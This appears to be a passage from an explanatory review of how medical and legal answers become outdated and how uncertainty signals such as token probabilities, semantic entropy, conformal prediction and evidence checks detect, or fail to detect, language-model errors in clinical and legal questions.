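Joan's record needs a date as well. *Timing of stroke risk reassessment in atrial fibrillation patients* points out that patients' scores change as they get older and develop new conditions. Joan had 1 point under the European score at 74 and 2 points when she turned 75. A model that reads last year's clinic letter could apply the current guideline correctly and still give an outdated answer.

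### How often medicine changes its answers

A change of score adjusts who gets a treatment, but sometimes a trial shows that an established treatment doesn't work. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues read 3,017 trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* between 2003 and 2017. They found 396 "medical reversals", meaning established practices that a randomized trial found no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

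That is 13% of the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed. Among the other 1,644, the share is 24%. A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Researchers tend to run trials of practices they already doubt, so neither figure shows how much of medicine is wrong.

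National guidelines, for example, used to recommend compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. But in a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more blisters and other injuries. A model that still recommends them for this purpose is giving outdated advice.

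Other reversals are less certain. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on 109, and there were no reviews of the other 78. The list includes mammograms for women in their forties because a trial of 160,921 women found that breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends mammograms from the age of 40, so a test built from the 2019 list would mark current US advice as wrong.

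Answers can also change between known and unknown. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) sorts the verdicts in summaries of Cochrane's systematic reviews into "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane is an organisation that pools all the studies it can find on a medical question and often repeats the review later. Of the 1,535 questions it had reviewed more than once, 512, or one in three, had changed verdict.

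Of the 512 questions whose verdict changed, 237 went from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, 160 went the other way, and only 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted". As an example of the first kind of change, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for large, well-designed trials. By 2019, the reviewers could say that the drugs may reduce repeat infections, though the benefit may be small and resistant bacteria are a risk. A model that still replies "nobody knows" sounds cautious, but its answer is out of date.

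### Guidelines that change one recommendation at a time

Guideline panels usually revise a whole document at once. For atrial fibrillation, European panels aim for a new edition every four years and an interim update every two, according to *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024). But an individual recommendation may survive several editions, or a large trial may undermine it a month after publication, so a guideline's age is a poor indicator of whether a particular recommendation still holds.

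A living guideline is meant to shorten the delay. The panel keeps searching for new studies and revises a single recommendation when the evidence changes, without waiting for the next edition. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran its guideline on COVID-19 drugs this way. In November 2020, WHO advised against the antiviral remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022 it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were likely to need hospital care, and in September 2022 it extended the suggestion to severe cases.

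All three versions appeared in less than two years, so "What does WHO advise about remdesivir?" has no fixed answer. A test designer who uses a living guideline has to save the exact version, because the web page may show different advice by the time anyone runs the test. Living guidelines also need a permanent staff, and doctors may miss some revisions. Living guidelines correct wrong official advice sooner, but they give a model more old versions to confuse with the current one.

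### When the old law is still the right law

Law changes too, but an old rule can still apply to events that happened before the change. Suppose the piano teacher's state requires landlords to give one month's notice, and an amendment raises this to two months from 1 July. She asks a chatbot in August about a notice her landlord sent in June. If the amendment covers only notices sent after it took effect, one month was enough. A model that tells her she was owed two months misinforms her, even though two months is the current rule.

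US courts generally presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly says so. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a woman who had suffered sexual harassment at work sought damages under an act that Congress passed while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court held that she couldn't have them, because applying the act would have created a new liability for things the employer had already done. Changes to court procedure more often apply to pending cases, so the model also has to identify what sort of rule has changed.

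Court decisions usually apply to events that came before them. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open, even to events before the decision. Many state courts follow a similar rule. So if it is unsettled in March whether a state's eviction statute protects subtenants, and the state's supreme court rules in September that it does, a subtenant whose landlord changed the locks in March can probably rely on the ruling if her case is still open.

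*When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), which introduced the CaseHOLD dataset, describes an overruling statement as one that nullifies an earlier decision as a precedent, through a valid statute or a decision by the same or a higher court. But a court may reject one part of a decision and leave the rest. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled the method of deferring to agencies from *Chevron* (1984) but preserved earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful, including *Chevron*'s own ruling about the Clean Air Act. A model would therefore be wrong to infer from the true statement "*Chevron* is overruled" that every result under *Chevron* is now invalid.

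A court decision under review needs a third label, because neither "valid" nor "overruled" describes it. In California, a published decision of an appeals court normally binds trial judges throughout the state. Once the state's supreme court agrees to review it, lawyers can generally cite it only for any persuasive value it has. If the supreme court later affirms the result on different grounds, the appeals court's reasoning may no longer be valid even though the outcome stands.

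### What tests of changed law measure

An overruling is fairly easy to recognise in the later decision. *When Does Pretraining Help?* notes that judges typically announce it in explicit language, which even simple keyword rules can detect. But a lawyer usually starts with the old case, which contains no warning because the judges wrote it before it was overruled. She therefore looks it up in a citator, a database of later decisions that records how each one treated the case.

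Tests of language models need to measure recognizing an overruling separately from recalling the current rule. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) is one of the few tests that address overruling directly. But a model that always identifies an overruling when given both decisions might still cite the old case when a user asks about it alone. To test this, researchers would have to ask about the legal rule without supplying either case, then check whether the model gives the old rule or the new one.

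Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a private test of legal questions, uses Canadian decisions issued after the models' training ended. It supplies the documents and instructs models to rely on them instead of general knowledge. The best model, Grok 4.3, answered 79% of the questions correctly, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models because scores have levelled off. A common error was to use general knowledge anyway. This matters when the law has changed, because a model's general knowledge includes the old rule. But Vals AI doesn't report separate scores for amended or overruled law, so its results can't show how often models relied on an old rule.

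### Why a superseded answer looks sound

Medicine at least has a direct test. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for a verdict on each of the 512 changed questions, without giving them any documents. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and two with further training on biomedical papers. All eight came out between 2023 and January 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The tested models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, and six of them matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones.

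Those figures are weak evidence that the models' knowledge is outdated. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would choose the outdated one a third of the time. DeepSeek-V3, the worst at 41%, was only about 7 points above that, and two models were just below it. The models' scores on the latest verdicts were also close to chance, so they mostly didn't know the answers in either version. The models' explanations are better evidence, because Vladika and colleagues often found references to decade-old reviews in them.

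The training data is a likely reason. OLMo 2, one of the eight models, has public training data, so the researchers could count how often each review's title appeared in it. The count fell almost steadily with each later year of publication. Other papers, news sites and health pages have had more time to repeat an older review, and those pages stay online when Cochrane publishes a new version.

Suppose a model's training data includes 900 pages with the old rule and 100 with the new one. The model will tend to assign the old rule a higher probability, and may give it all ten times a user asks. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, which withholds an answer when two attempts disagree, would then miss the error because the answers agree. A classifier trained to recognise unanswerable questions wouldn't flag the question either, because it has an answer. Statistical guarantees set on old questions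 can also fail, because the rule change alters the relationship between confidence and correctness.

Vladika and colleagues collected the models' verdicts and explanations but didn't measure confidence, so their results don't show whether models give outdated answers with high confidence. This would be easy to test by comparing confidence on the 115 questions whose verdict switched between "supported" and "refuted" with confidence on questions whose verdict never changed. If the two are similar, output confidence can't identify outdated answers. Until someone runs this test, the argument from training data is plausible but incomplete.

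A shorter gap between training and release wouldn't remove the problem. Most of the latest verdicts were from before 2023, when the models' training data ended, so the new answers were probably available to the models, but they had seen more of the old ones.

### Retrieval and conflicting sources

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Vladika and colleagues added just the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and this improved the answers. They also warn that models sometimes disregard retrieved text and answer from what they learned in training, as Vals AI observed with court cases.

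Retrieval shifts the problem of staying up to date from the model to the document collection. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a research prototype designed to answer questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the three best matches to a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. The documents include field manuals and guidelines from WHO, British and American bodies, and the health authorities of Tanzania and Zanzibar.

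Ren tested whether models stay faithful to their sources by giving them relevant passages for 2,989 questions and looking for answers that contradicted the passages. In 16 cases the passages contradicted each other, so any definite answer would have disagreed with one of them. Ren doesn't claim to know whether the differences matter clinically.

Guidance differs on when a woman who vomits after taking emergency contraceptive pills needs another dose. *A Book for Midwives*, a field manual, advises repeating the dose if she vomits within three hours, but WHO's guidance sets the limit at two hours for the same kind of pill. If she vomits two and a half hours after taking the pills, only the field manual calls for another dose. The WHO passage also gives a three-hour limit for a different drug, ulipristal acetate, so a model that combines the passages carelessly could apply that limit to the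 wrong pill.

In another case, two WHO documents give different starting points for active labour. A set of training modules from 2008 puts it at a cervical opening of 4 cm, and the *Labour Care Guide* from 2020 puts it at 5 cm. WHO moved the starting point to 5 cm in 2018, so the 4 cm passage is obsolete. The model needs that information, but a similarity search can't provide it, because the two passages are equally relevant to the question.

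Choosing the newest source would settle the labour question, but it isn't a safe general rule. The newest document may come from a country with different drugs or laws, or may repeat old advice without checking it. The local source may be out of date, since a national protocol can be older than the international one it adapts. For the contraceptive pills, the publishers may consider both sources current. A careful reply would give both limits, name the sources and tell the nurse to check the protocol her clinic follows. Ren lists similar options and leaves the choice to clinicians.

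The 16 conflicts are also probably an undercount, because Ren found them by investigating answers that had already failed a check. A nurse using the system would see a conflict only if both passages were among the three that the search returned. A search that returns only the 4 cm passage produces a confident answer with a genuine WHO citation. Rewording a question slightly can also change which passages the search returns. When Ren asked about the same pregnant patient with "severe nausea" and then with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical name for it, the system retrieved different passages and gave a much vaguer answer the second time.

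Retrieval didn't improve MAM-AI's answers on average either. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, the model covered 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. The cases weren't chosen for having changed answers, so they don't fairly test whether retrieval keeps answers current. Retrieval could make answers to stable questions less complete and still improve answers where guidance has changed. The citations also let a nurse check where the advice came from. To find out whether retrieval corrects outdated answers, researchers would need to test it on questions like the 512 changed ones, with both old and new documents in the collection.

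For offline use, Ren ships the documents as a fixed, numbered bundle. An auditor can then reconstruct exactly what the model could have read, but a withdrawn guideline stays on the device until somebody installs a new bundle.

### What a dated label would record

Each passage in MAM-AI carries a source name, a page number and a code that identifies its exact text. This is enough to trace a citation. It doesn't tell the model which country the advice is for or when someone last confirmed that it was current. A label for a test question needs at least the source, its version, the jurisdiction and the date of review, and for law it also needs the period of events that the rule governs. Here are two illustrative labels, with the tenant's state still fictional and invented review dates:

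| | Joan's anticoagulant | The piano teacher's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Recommended, with or without diabetes | One month is enough |
| Source | European guideline on atrial fibrillation | State eviction statute |
| Version | 30 August 2024 | Text before the July 2026 amendment |
| Jurisdiction | Europe, where no local score replaces it | The tenant's state |
| Applies to | Patients aged 75 or over | Notices sent before 1 July 2026 |
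| Last reviewed | 1 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 |

The version identifies the text. For example, the European Society of Cardiology dates its guideline 30 August 2024. The review date records when someone last checked that nothing had replaced that text. A 2008 document that an expert checked last month may be safer to use than a 2022 document that nobody has checked since. In Joan's case, the planned two-year interim update is due after the last review, so someone should check again before using the label.

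Keeping 500 labels current takes about 83 hours a year if each is rechecked annually and each check takes ten minutes. Designers can reduce this work by linking each label to its source and rechecking it only when the source changes, but this will miss a new trial or court decision published elsewhere.

When an answer changes, the designer should give the old label an end date instead of deleting it. The designer can then use the same test to ask about both the 2019 rule and the current one, and can count superseded answers separately from other mistakes. The designer can also reward a model for warning that its knowledge may be out of date. For example, a model that gives an old rule can help Joan's doctor correct it by saying, "Under CHADS2, this depends on whether she has diabetes, but check whether your current guideline still uses that score."

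## The signals detectors use and what each can see

Researchers can use a dated, carefully reviewed label to check whether a detector flagged the right questions, but the detector has to work without that label. It relies on signals such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, how much the model's answers vary, or whether outside documents support them. Most of these signals describe the model, and a model can assign high probability to an answer that doctors or lawyers still dispute.

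### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest signal comes from the probabilities of the tokens it chose. If a model answers in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long answers score low on this measure because they are long, so some detectors instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is about 0.71.

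Either figure can be computed from a single answer, but it measures confidence in particular words. "Restart apixaban" and "She should go back on the drug" mean the same thing, so a model that splits its probability between them looks less certain than it is.

A stated-confidence detector prompts the model to rate how sure it is of its answer. Often the model answers first, and a second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and requests a score. A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether the answer is true and records the probability it gives to "true". The weakness of both methods is that the model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested both on MedQA exam questions with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.585, and P(True)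 reached 0.602, where 0.5 is chance.

The form of the confidence question matters too. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 interview simulated patients and decide after each reply whether to diagnose or keep asking. When GPT-4 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it stopped after about two rounds and got 54% to 62% of the diagnoses right, depending on the dataset. When it answered yes or no to whether it was ready to diagnose, it continued for eight or nine rounds and got 62% to 66% right. A stricter cut-off on the five-point scale might have narrowed the gap.

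### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A guessed answer will often change when the model gets the same question again, so repeated sampling runs each question several times. The temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is, has to be above zero, or the answers will be nearly identical.

The detector then needs to measure how far the answers differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this in 2023. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The detector then applies the entropy formula that He and colleagues used for disagreement among interpreters, with *p*ₖ now standing for the share of answers in group *k*:

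H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Suppose the daughter of the 78-year-old woman who bled last month asks whether her mother should go back on her blood thinner, and a detector samples ten answers:

| Meaning of the answer | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart apixaban | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Leave it off | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Take aspirin instead | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

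If all ten answers had meant "restart", the entropy would be 0, and if all ten had meant different things, it would be 3.32. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded versions of "restart" would also score 3.32, and the detector would flag a model that had given the same advice every time.

### How the signals compare on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared these signals on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from two clinical datasets, covering 11 specialties from cardiology to occupational therapy. They tested ten open models, including general models, models trained to reason at length and models with extra biomedical training. Semantic entropy did best overall. It was easy to calculate here, because they could group answers by the option chosen instead of by meaning. These are the AUROCs for the two reasoning models:

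| Signal | Answers needed | DeepSeek R1 70B | s1.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The third row is Testoni and Calixto's method, which takes less compute. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's reasoning, then trained a simple statistical model to predict from these counts whether an answer was right. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers in both DeepSeek R1 and s1.1. But "Wait" was associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek R1 and with right ones in s1.1, so a developer would have to retrain the detector for each new model.

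A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give better warnings. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered only 51% of the questions correctly, yet its entropy separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model's. Larger models made fewer errors but often gave the same wrong answer each time. Results also varied by specialty. GPT-4.1, tested separately, answered about 90% of the questions correctly in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but its AUROC was 0.90 in one and 0.75 in the other. With 145 questions per specialty, each AUROC is based on only about 15 wrong answers, so chance may account for some of the difference.

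In speech-language pathology, every model scored between 27% and 35%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 31%, and its entropy was no better than chance at identifying its errors. The same models did well in the other ten specialties, so the answer key may be wrong, and no detector can predict errors in an answer key.

Each question had one accepted answer, which was among the options. The benchmark therefore measures how well these signals detect model gaps. It doesn't include the other five kinds of unknown.

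### Conformal prediction

An entropy of 1.3 doesn't tell a doctor how often such answers are wrong. Conformal prediction uses past questions with known answers to turn a score into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Testoni and Calixto did it in these steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of questions whose answers are known. They used 320 per specialty.
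2. Ask the model each question 20 times and note how often it picks the right answer. If it does so 17 times, the question's score is 1 − 17/20 = 0.15.
3. Put the scores in order and find the value that 90% of them don't exceed. Suppose this threshold is 0.65.
4. Ask the model a new question 20 times and keep every option whose score is no higher than 0.65. An option needs at least 7 of the 20 votes to stay.

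If 18 of the 20 answers to the new question are B, only B stays in the set. If they split 11 to 9 between B and C, both stay, and the system can pass the choice to a doctor. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of misses the designer will accept, here 10%. The guarantee holds only if the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. A hospital that calibrates a system on exam questions and then uses it for messages from worried relatives no longer has the guarantee.

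The three models that Testoni and Calixto tested this way gave mixed results:

| Model | Votes needed out of 20 | Sets with the right answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 5 | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4 | 90.1% | 1.40 |

Llama missed the 90% target by more than chance would usually explain on about 870 questions. The calibration questions probably differed from the test questions, even though both came from the same dataset. The guarantee also covers only the average across all questions. OpenBioLLM met the target overall, but its sets contained the right answer for only 86% of questions on infectious diseases, compared with 92% in cardiology. A specialist in infectious diseases who relied on the overall figure would be overconfident.

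The guarantee doesn't directly cover abstention either. Suppose a system answers only when one option remains in the set. Out of 100 questions, 80 have one-option sets, and 10 of those sets miss the right answer. The other 20 sets all contain it. The system has met its 90% target, but 10 of its 80 answers, or 12.5%, are wrong.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit that error rate instead. For each possible threshold, their method finds the error rate among the calibration questions the system would answer, then adds a margin for chance. It picks the most permissive threshold whose total stays within the limit. One version of the margin is √(ln(1/γ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of answered questions and γ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Suppose a hospital sets the limit at 10% and γ at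 5%. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the error rate is 5% and the margin is 8.7 points, so the threshold fails with a total of 13.7%. If 50 of 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is the same but the margin shrinks to 3.9 points, so the threshold passes with a total of 8.9%. Comparing many thresholds requires a larger margin. The method also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions.

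Models don't always abstain more when their measured uncertainty is higher. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, compared abstention with uncertainty on MedQA and AMBOSS questions. Models generally abstained more when their conformal sets were larger, but step-by-step reasoning weakened this link. With one of the two scoring methods, the link became slightly negative on the easier questions. These preliminary results suggest that a developer who switches on reasoning should recheck the abstention rule.

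### When every answer is the same and wrong

Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in a medical question-answering system built by other researchers. The system takes eight answers from one model. If they disagree, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point and asks again, until all eight agree or it has run eight rounds.

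With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 MedQA questions (59% of the total), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). The error rate for unanimous answers was 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. Entropy is 0 whenever all eight answers agree, so no entropy threshold can separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones.

Agreement reached later was even less reliable, and by the fourth round 58.2% of the agreed answers were wrong. This is partly because the system instructs the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to telling it to agree. So the final vote had an AUROC of 0.512, barely above chance, while the entropy of the first eight answers reached 0.681.

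ProbeGuard, the researchers' own detector, uses the record of how agreement formed. Its features include how many rounds the system needed, how long a minority disagreed and whether new searches kept returning the same documents. Across all questions it scored 0.696, hardly better than first-round entropy. It is more useful for unanimous answers, where it makes two additional checks.

One check uses a second language model to compare the reasons behind the eight answers, scoring how far the conclusions imply one another. If the model being tested has learned why a drug is right, its explanations should support one another, but if it is justifying a misconception, it may give a different reason each time. This check alone had an AUROC of only 0.587.

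The other check challenges the consensus. The model writes search queries for evidence against its answer, the system retrieves documents, and all eight copies read them and answer again. Across three benchmarks, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong consensus answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The documents caused most of these changes. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 results, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

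At those rates, in a group like the MedQA one, with 100 wrong answers and 646 right ones, the challenge would overturn 14 to 27 of the wrong answers and 21 to 36 of the right ones. An overturned answer would then have a 28% to 56% chance of being wrong, up from 13.4%, so a clinician should review it. An answer that survived would still have a 10% to 12% chance of being wrong, only slightly lower than before the challenge.

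Combining both checks raised the AUROC to 0.685, and adding token probability raised it to 0.730. With the two checks and a calibration step similar to Dong and Shinnou's, ProbeGuard could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions while keeping errors under a 15% limit. The observed error rate was 9.0%. When the researchers pooled calibration questions from MedQA and another medical benchmark, no threshold passed because the two sets had different error rates, which shows why calibration questions have to resemble the new ones.

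All three models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, and every question was multiple choice. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers far more readily than Qwen3-8B, dropping up to 28.3% of its correct consensus answers. A larger model might repeat the same mistake across fewer samples, or it might keep its wrong answers more often, but these results don't show which.

### Checking the evidence before answering

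A detector can also use information from outside the model before the model answers. Dang and colleagues built KnowGuard for diagnostic interviews, in which the model starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In these interviews, abstaining means asking the patient another question.

KnowGuard uses a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms joined by labelled links. The graph has about 22,000 terms and over 100,000 links, drawn from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. After each reply from the patient, KnowGuard searches for links related to what the patient said and follows connections from those it has already found. One link it found connects a class of HIV drugs with acute pancreatitis. KnowGuard then ranks the links by relevance to the case and gives the best ones, with their source text, to the model, which decides whether it has enough information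 to make a diagnosis.

Suppose a man with abdominal pain mentions that he takes medicine for HIV. A model relying on its own confidence might diagnose a stomach upset. A model that uses the link between some HIV drugs and pancreatitis has a reason to ask which drugs he takes and whether the pain spreads to his back.

The strongest rival method by accuracy asked the model whether it was ready to diagnose, several times over and with reasons. Here is how the two compared using GPT-4:

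| Cases based on | Asking the model if it is ready | KnowGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA | 64.6% right after 13.8 rounds | 73.2% right after 5.3 rounds |
| MedQA | 72.9% right after 13.0 rounds | 74.1% right after 5.4 rounds |
| CRAFT-MD | 70.0% right after 12.2 rounds | 72.0% right after 6.5 rounds |

KnowGuard made its large gain in accuracy on AfriMed-QA. On the other two sets it mainly saved time, which matters to a sick person who would otherwise have to answer a dozen questions.

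Retrieval alone helped much less. On the MedQA cases, accuracy was 64.2% without retrieval, 64.8% with ordinary text passages, 70.7% with the graph added, and 74.3% with the links also ranked. Under a rival method that supplied whole documents, GPT-4 made a diagnosis after about two or three rounds, with accuracy below 60%. The added text apparently made it more likely to answer early but did not improve its accuracy.

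Dang and colleagues credit KnowGuard's success to better recognition of the limits of the evidence. But the graph also supplies medical knowledge, and a model with information about the HIV drugs will diagnose more accurately even if it is no better at deciding when to stop. Accuracy and the number of rounds can't separate these effects. Every simulated patient also had an established diagnosis, so KnowGuard was never tested on a case that no amount of questioning would resolve. Afane and colleagues' test of evidence checklists on benefit claims has the same limit, since an official could resolve each inconclusive claim by obtaining more facts.

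### Unstable answers to legal questions

In law, the main test of repeated sampling, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), measured whether models give different answers to the same question. It used 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and giving the facts and the best arguments for each side. The tested models then had to say which party should win.

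The researchers asked each question 20 times at temperature 0, the setting for always choosing the most probable token. They called a model unstable on a question if it didn't name the same winner all 20 times.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

In a further test on 50 of the questions, o1 was unstable on 28%, although its temperature was fixed at 1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

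Companies don't reveal enough about their systems for anyone to be sure why answers vary at temperature 0. One likely reason is that different servers round numbers slightly differently. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and one different word early in a long analysis can lead to a different conclusion about which side wins. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the arguments.

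This study gives little support for law firms using a model's instability to find unsettled points of law. All 500 questions had divided the judges, so there were no easy ones for comparison. If legal difficulty were the main cause of instability, all three models should have given unstable answers to the same questions. They did so on only 24, compared with about 12 expected if the models had varied independently, and the correlations between their stability scores were 0.12 to 0.18. Some questions may well be harder for every model, but most of the instability was specific to one model.

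A model can also give the same answer every time when the law is unsettled. Claude 3.5 named the same winner all 20 times in each of 447 cases that had divided experienced judges. A detector that relied on repeated answers from Claude would have classified all 447 as settled.

To test the idea properly, researchers would need to add appeals that the judges decided unanimously and ask lawyers to rate how difficult each question is without seeing the result. The summaries would also have to change, because o1 had instructions to present both sides with equal strength, which could make a lopsided case look close.

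In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) use 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and vary the quality of the advocates' arguments. They point out that a judge should be open to a better argument without simply siding with the better advocate. A model may therefore be right to change its verdict after reading a strong brief, but not when the file is identical.

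### Agreement between models

A detector can also send the same question to several models and measure how many give the same answer, which may catch a mistake that one model repeats. The agreement gate that Demir tested on legal citations does this with two models. The method depends on the models making different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text often make the same ones.

In the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, pairs of models named the same winner 70% to 79% of the time. Two models that each matched the court about half the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on only about 50% of the questions. The models evidently shared leanings that the judges didn't. The five-paragraph summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, which would push all the models the same way. Even when three models agreed, a lawyer would have had little reason to expect the court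 to agree with them.

Agreement among models is more informative when a question resembles many others. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%, and differently trained models kept giving the same answer. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual.

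If a client's contract is missing a page, agreement between models is good evidence of what such contracts usually contain, but much weaker evidence of what this client agreed to, particularly if she negotiated a special term. The page's contents are a missing fact, so the detector should still prompt her for a copy if she has one.

### Why answers vary

Of the ten sampled answers about the mother, six favored restarting apixaban, three favored leaving it off and one favored aspirin, which gives an entropy of 1.295 bits. That entropy could have several causes, and the daughter needs a different reply for each.

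The wording of a question may affect the answer. A model asked whether it is "safe" to restart a blood thinner may focus on bleeding, while one asked whether a patient "needs" the drug may focus on strokes. Repeating the same question doesn't test for this. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, finds that a model can become more stable across repeated calls while becoming less stable across rewordings, or the reverse.

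*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on contracts. One change to the task's layout altered 15 of Qwen-3.5-4B's 90 labels. Nine of those changes corrected an error, three introduced one, and three replaced one wrong label with another. The same layout change altered four labels from the decision model Jev, but asking Jev the identical question twice also altered four. Without that comparison, a researcher might have attributed chance variation to the layout.

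The model may also have learned too little about how doctors treat patients after a bleed, so its answers are guesses. Or it may have learned enough but fill in the missing facts differently each time, so that six answers are based on a healed ulcer and three on a bleed in the brain. It may also have learned from specialists who disagree, and repeat one side's view or the other's.

A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

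- Reword the question without changing the facts. If the most common answer changes, wording is part of the cause.
- Add the missing facts, such as where the mother bled. If the answers now agree, the question was missing facts.
- Supply the current guideline. If that brings the answers together, the model had a gap.

If the answers still vary after all this, the question may be open or contested, and someone should ask specialists which it is. The tests are imperfect because a guideline that presents only one side of a dispute can make a model's answers consistent, and because a model may fail to use a document it has been given.

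A model's answers may also not vary at all on questions where people really disagree. In *AcuityBench*, models asked the same question five times didn't reproduce the spread of the doctors' votes. Models tend to repeat themselves on moral questions too. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare scenarios to 19 model configurations ten times each, with questions such as how responsible people are for their own behaviour. Depending on the question, a typical configuration gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, compared with 14% or 20% by chance. A detector that looked for variation would often miss that people can reasonably disagree about such questions.

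### Which signals suit which unknowns

The table below shows whether each signal can detect each of the six kinds of unknown. "Yes" means the signal can draw on the relevant information. "Sometimes" means it works only if the unknown happens to make the answers or their probabilities vary. The entries are judgements about what is possible in principle, and actual detectors often do worse.

| Signal | Model gap | Missing facts | Open question | Contested question | Outcome uncertainty | Superseded answer |
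|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes, if asked | Yes, if asked | Yes, if asked | Yes, if asked | Rarely |
| Repeated sampling | Yes, unless the error repeats | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Agreement between models | Yes, unless they share the error | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | If one has learned the new answer |
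| Checks on evidence | Yes | Yes, if a source lists the facts needed | Partly | Yes, if the collection has both sides | Yes, if a source gives the odds | Yes, if the collection has the new version |

Conformal prediction has no row in the table because it detects only what its underlying score detects. Its guarantee, for example that 90% of its answer sets contain the right answer, also assumes that a right answer exists. If no court has ruled on whether a statute protects subtenants, it is unclear what the guarantee means for that question.

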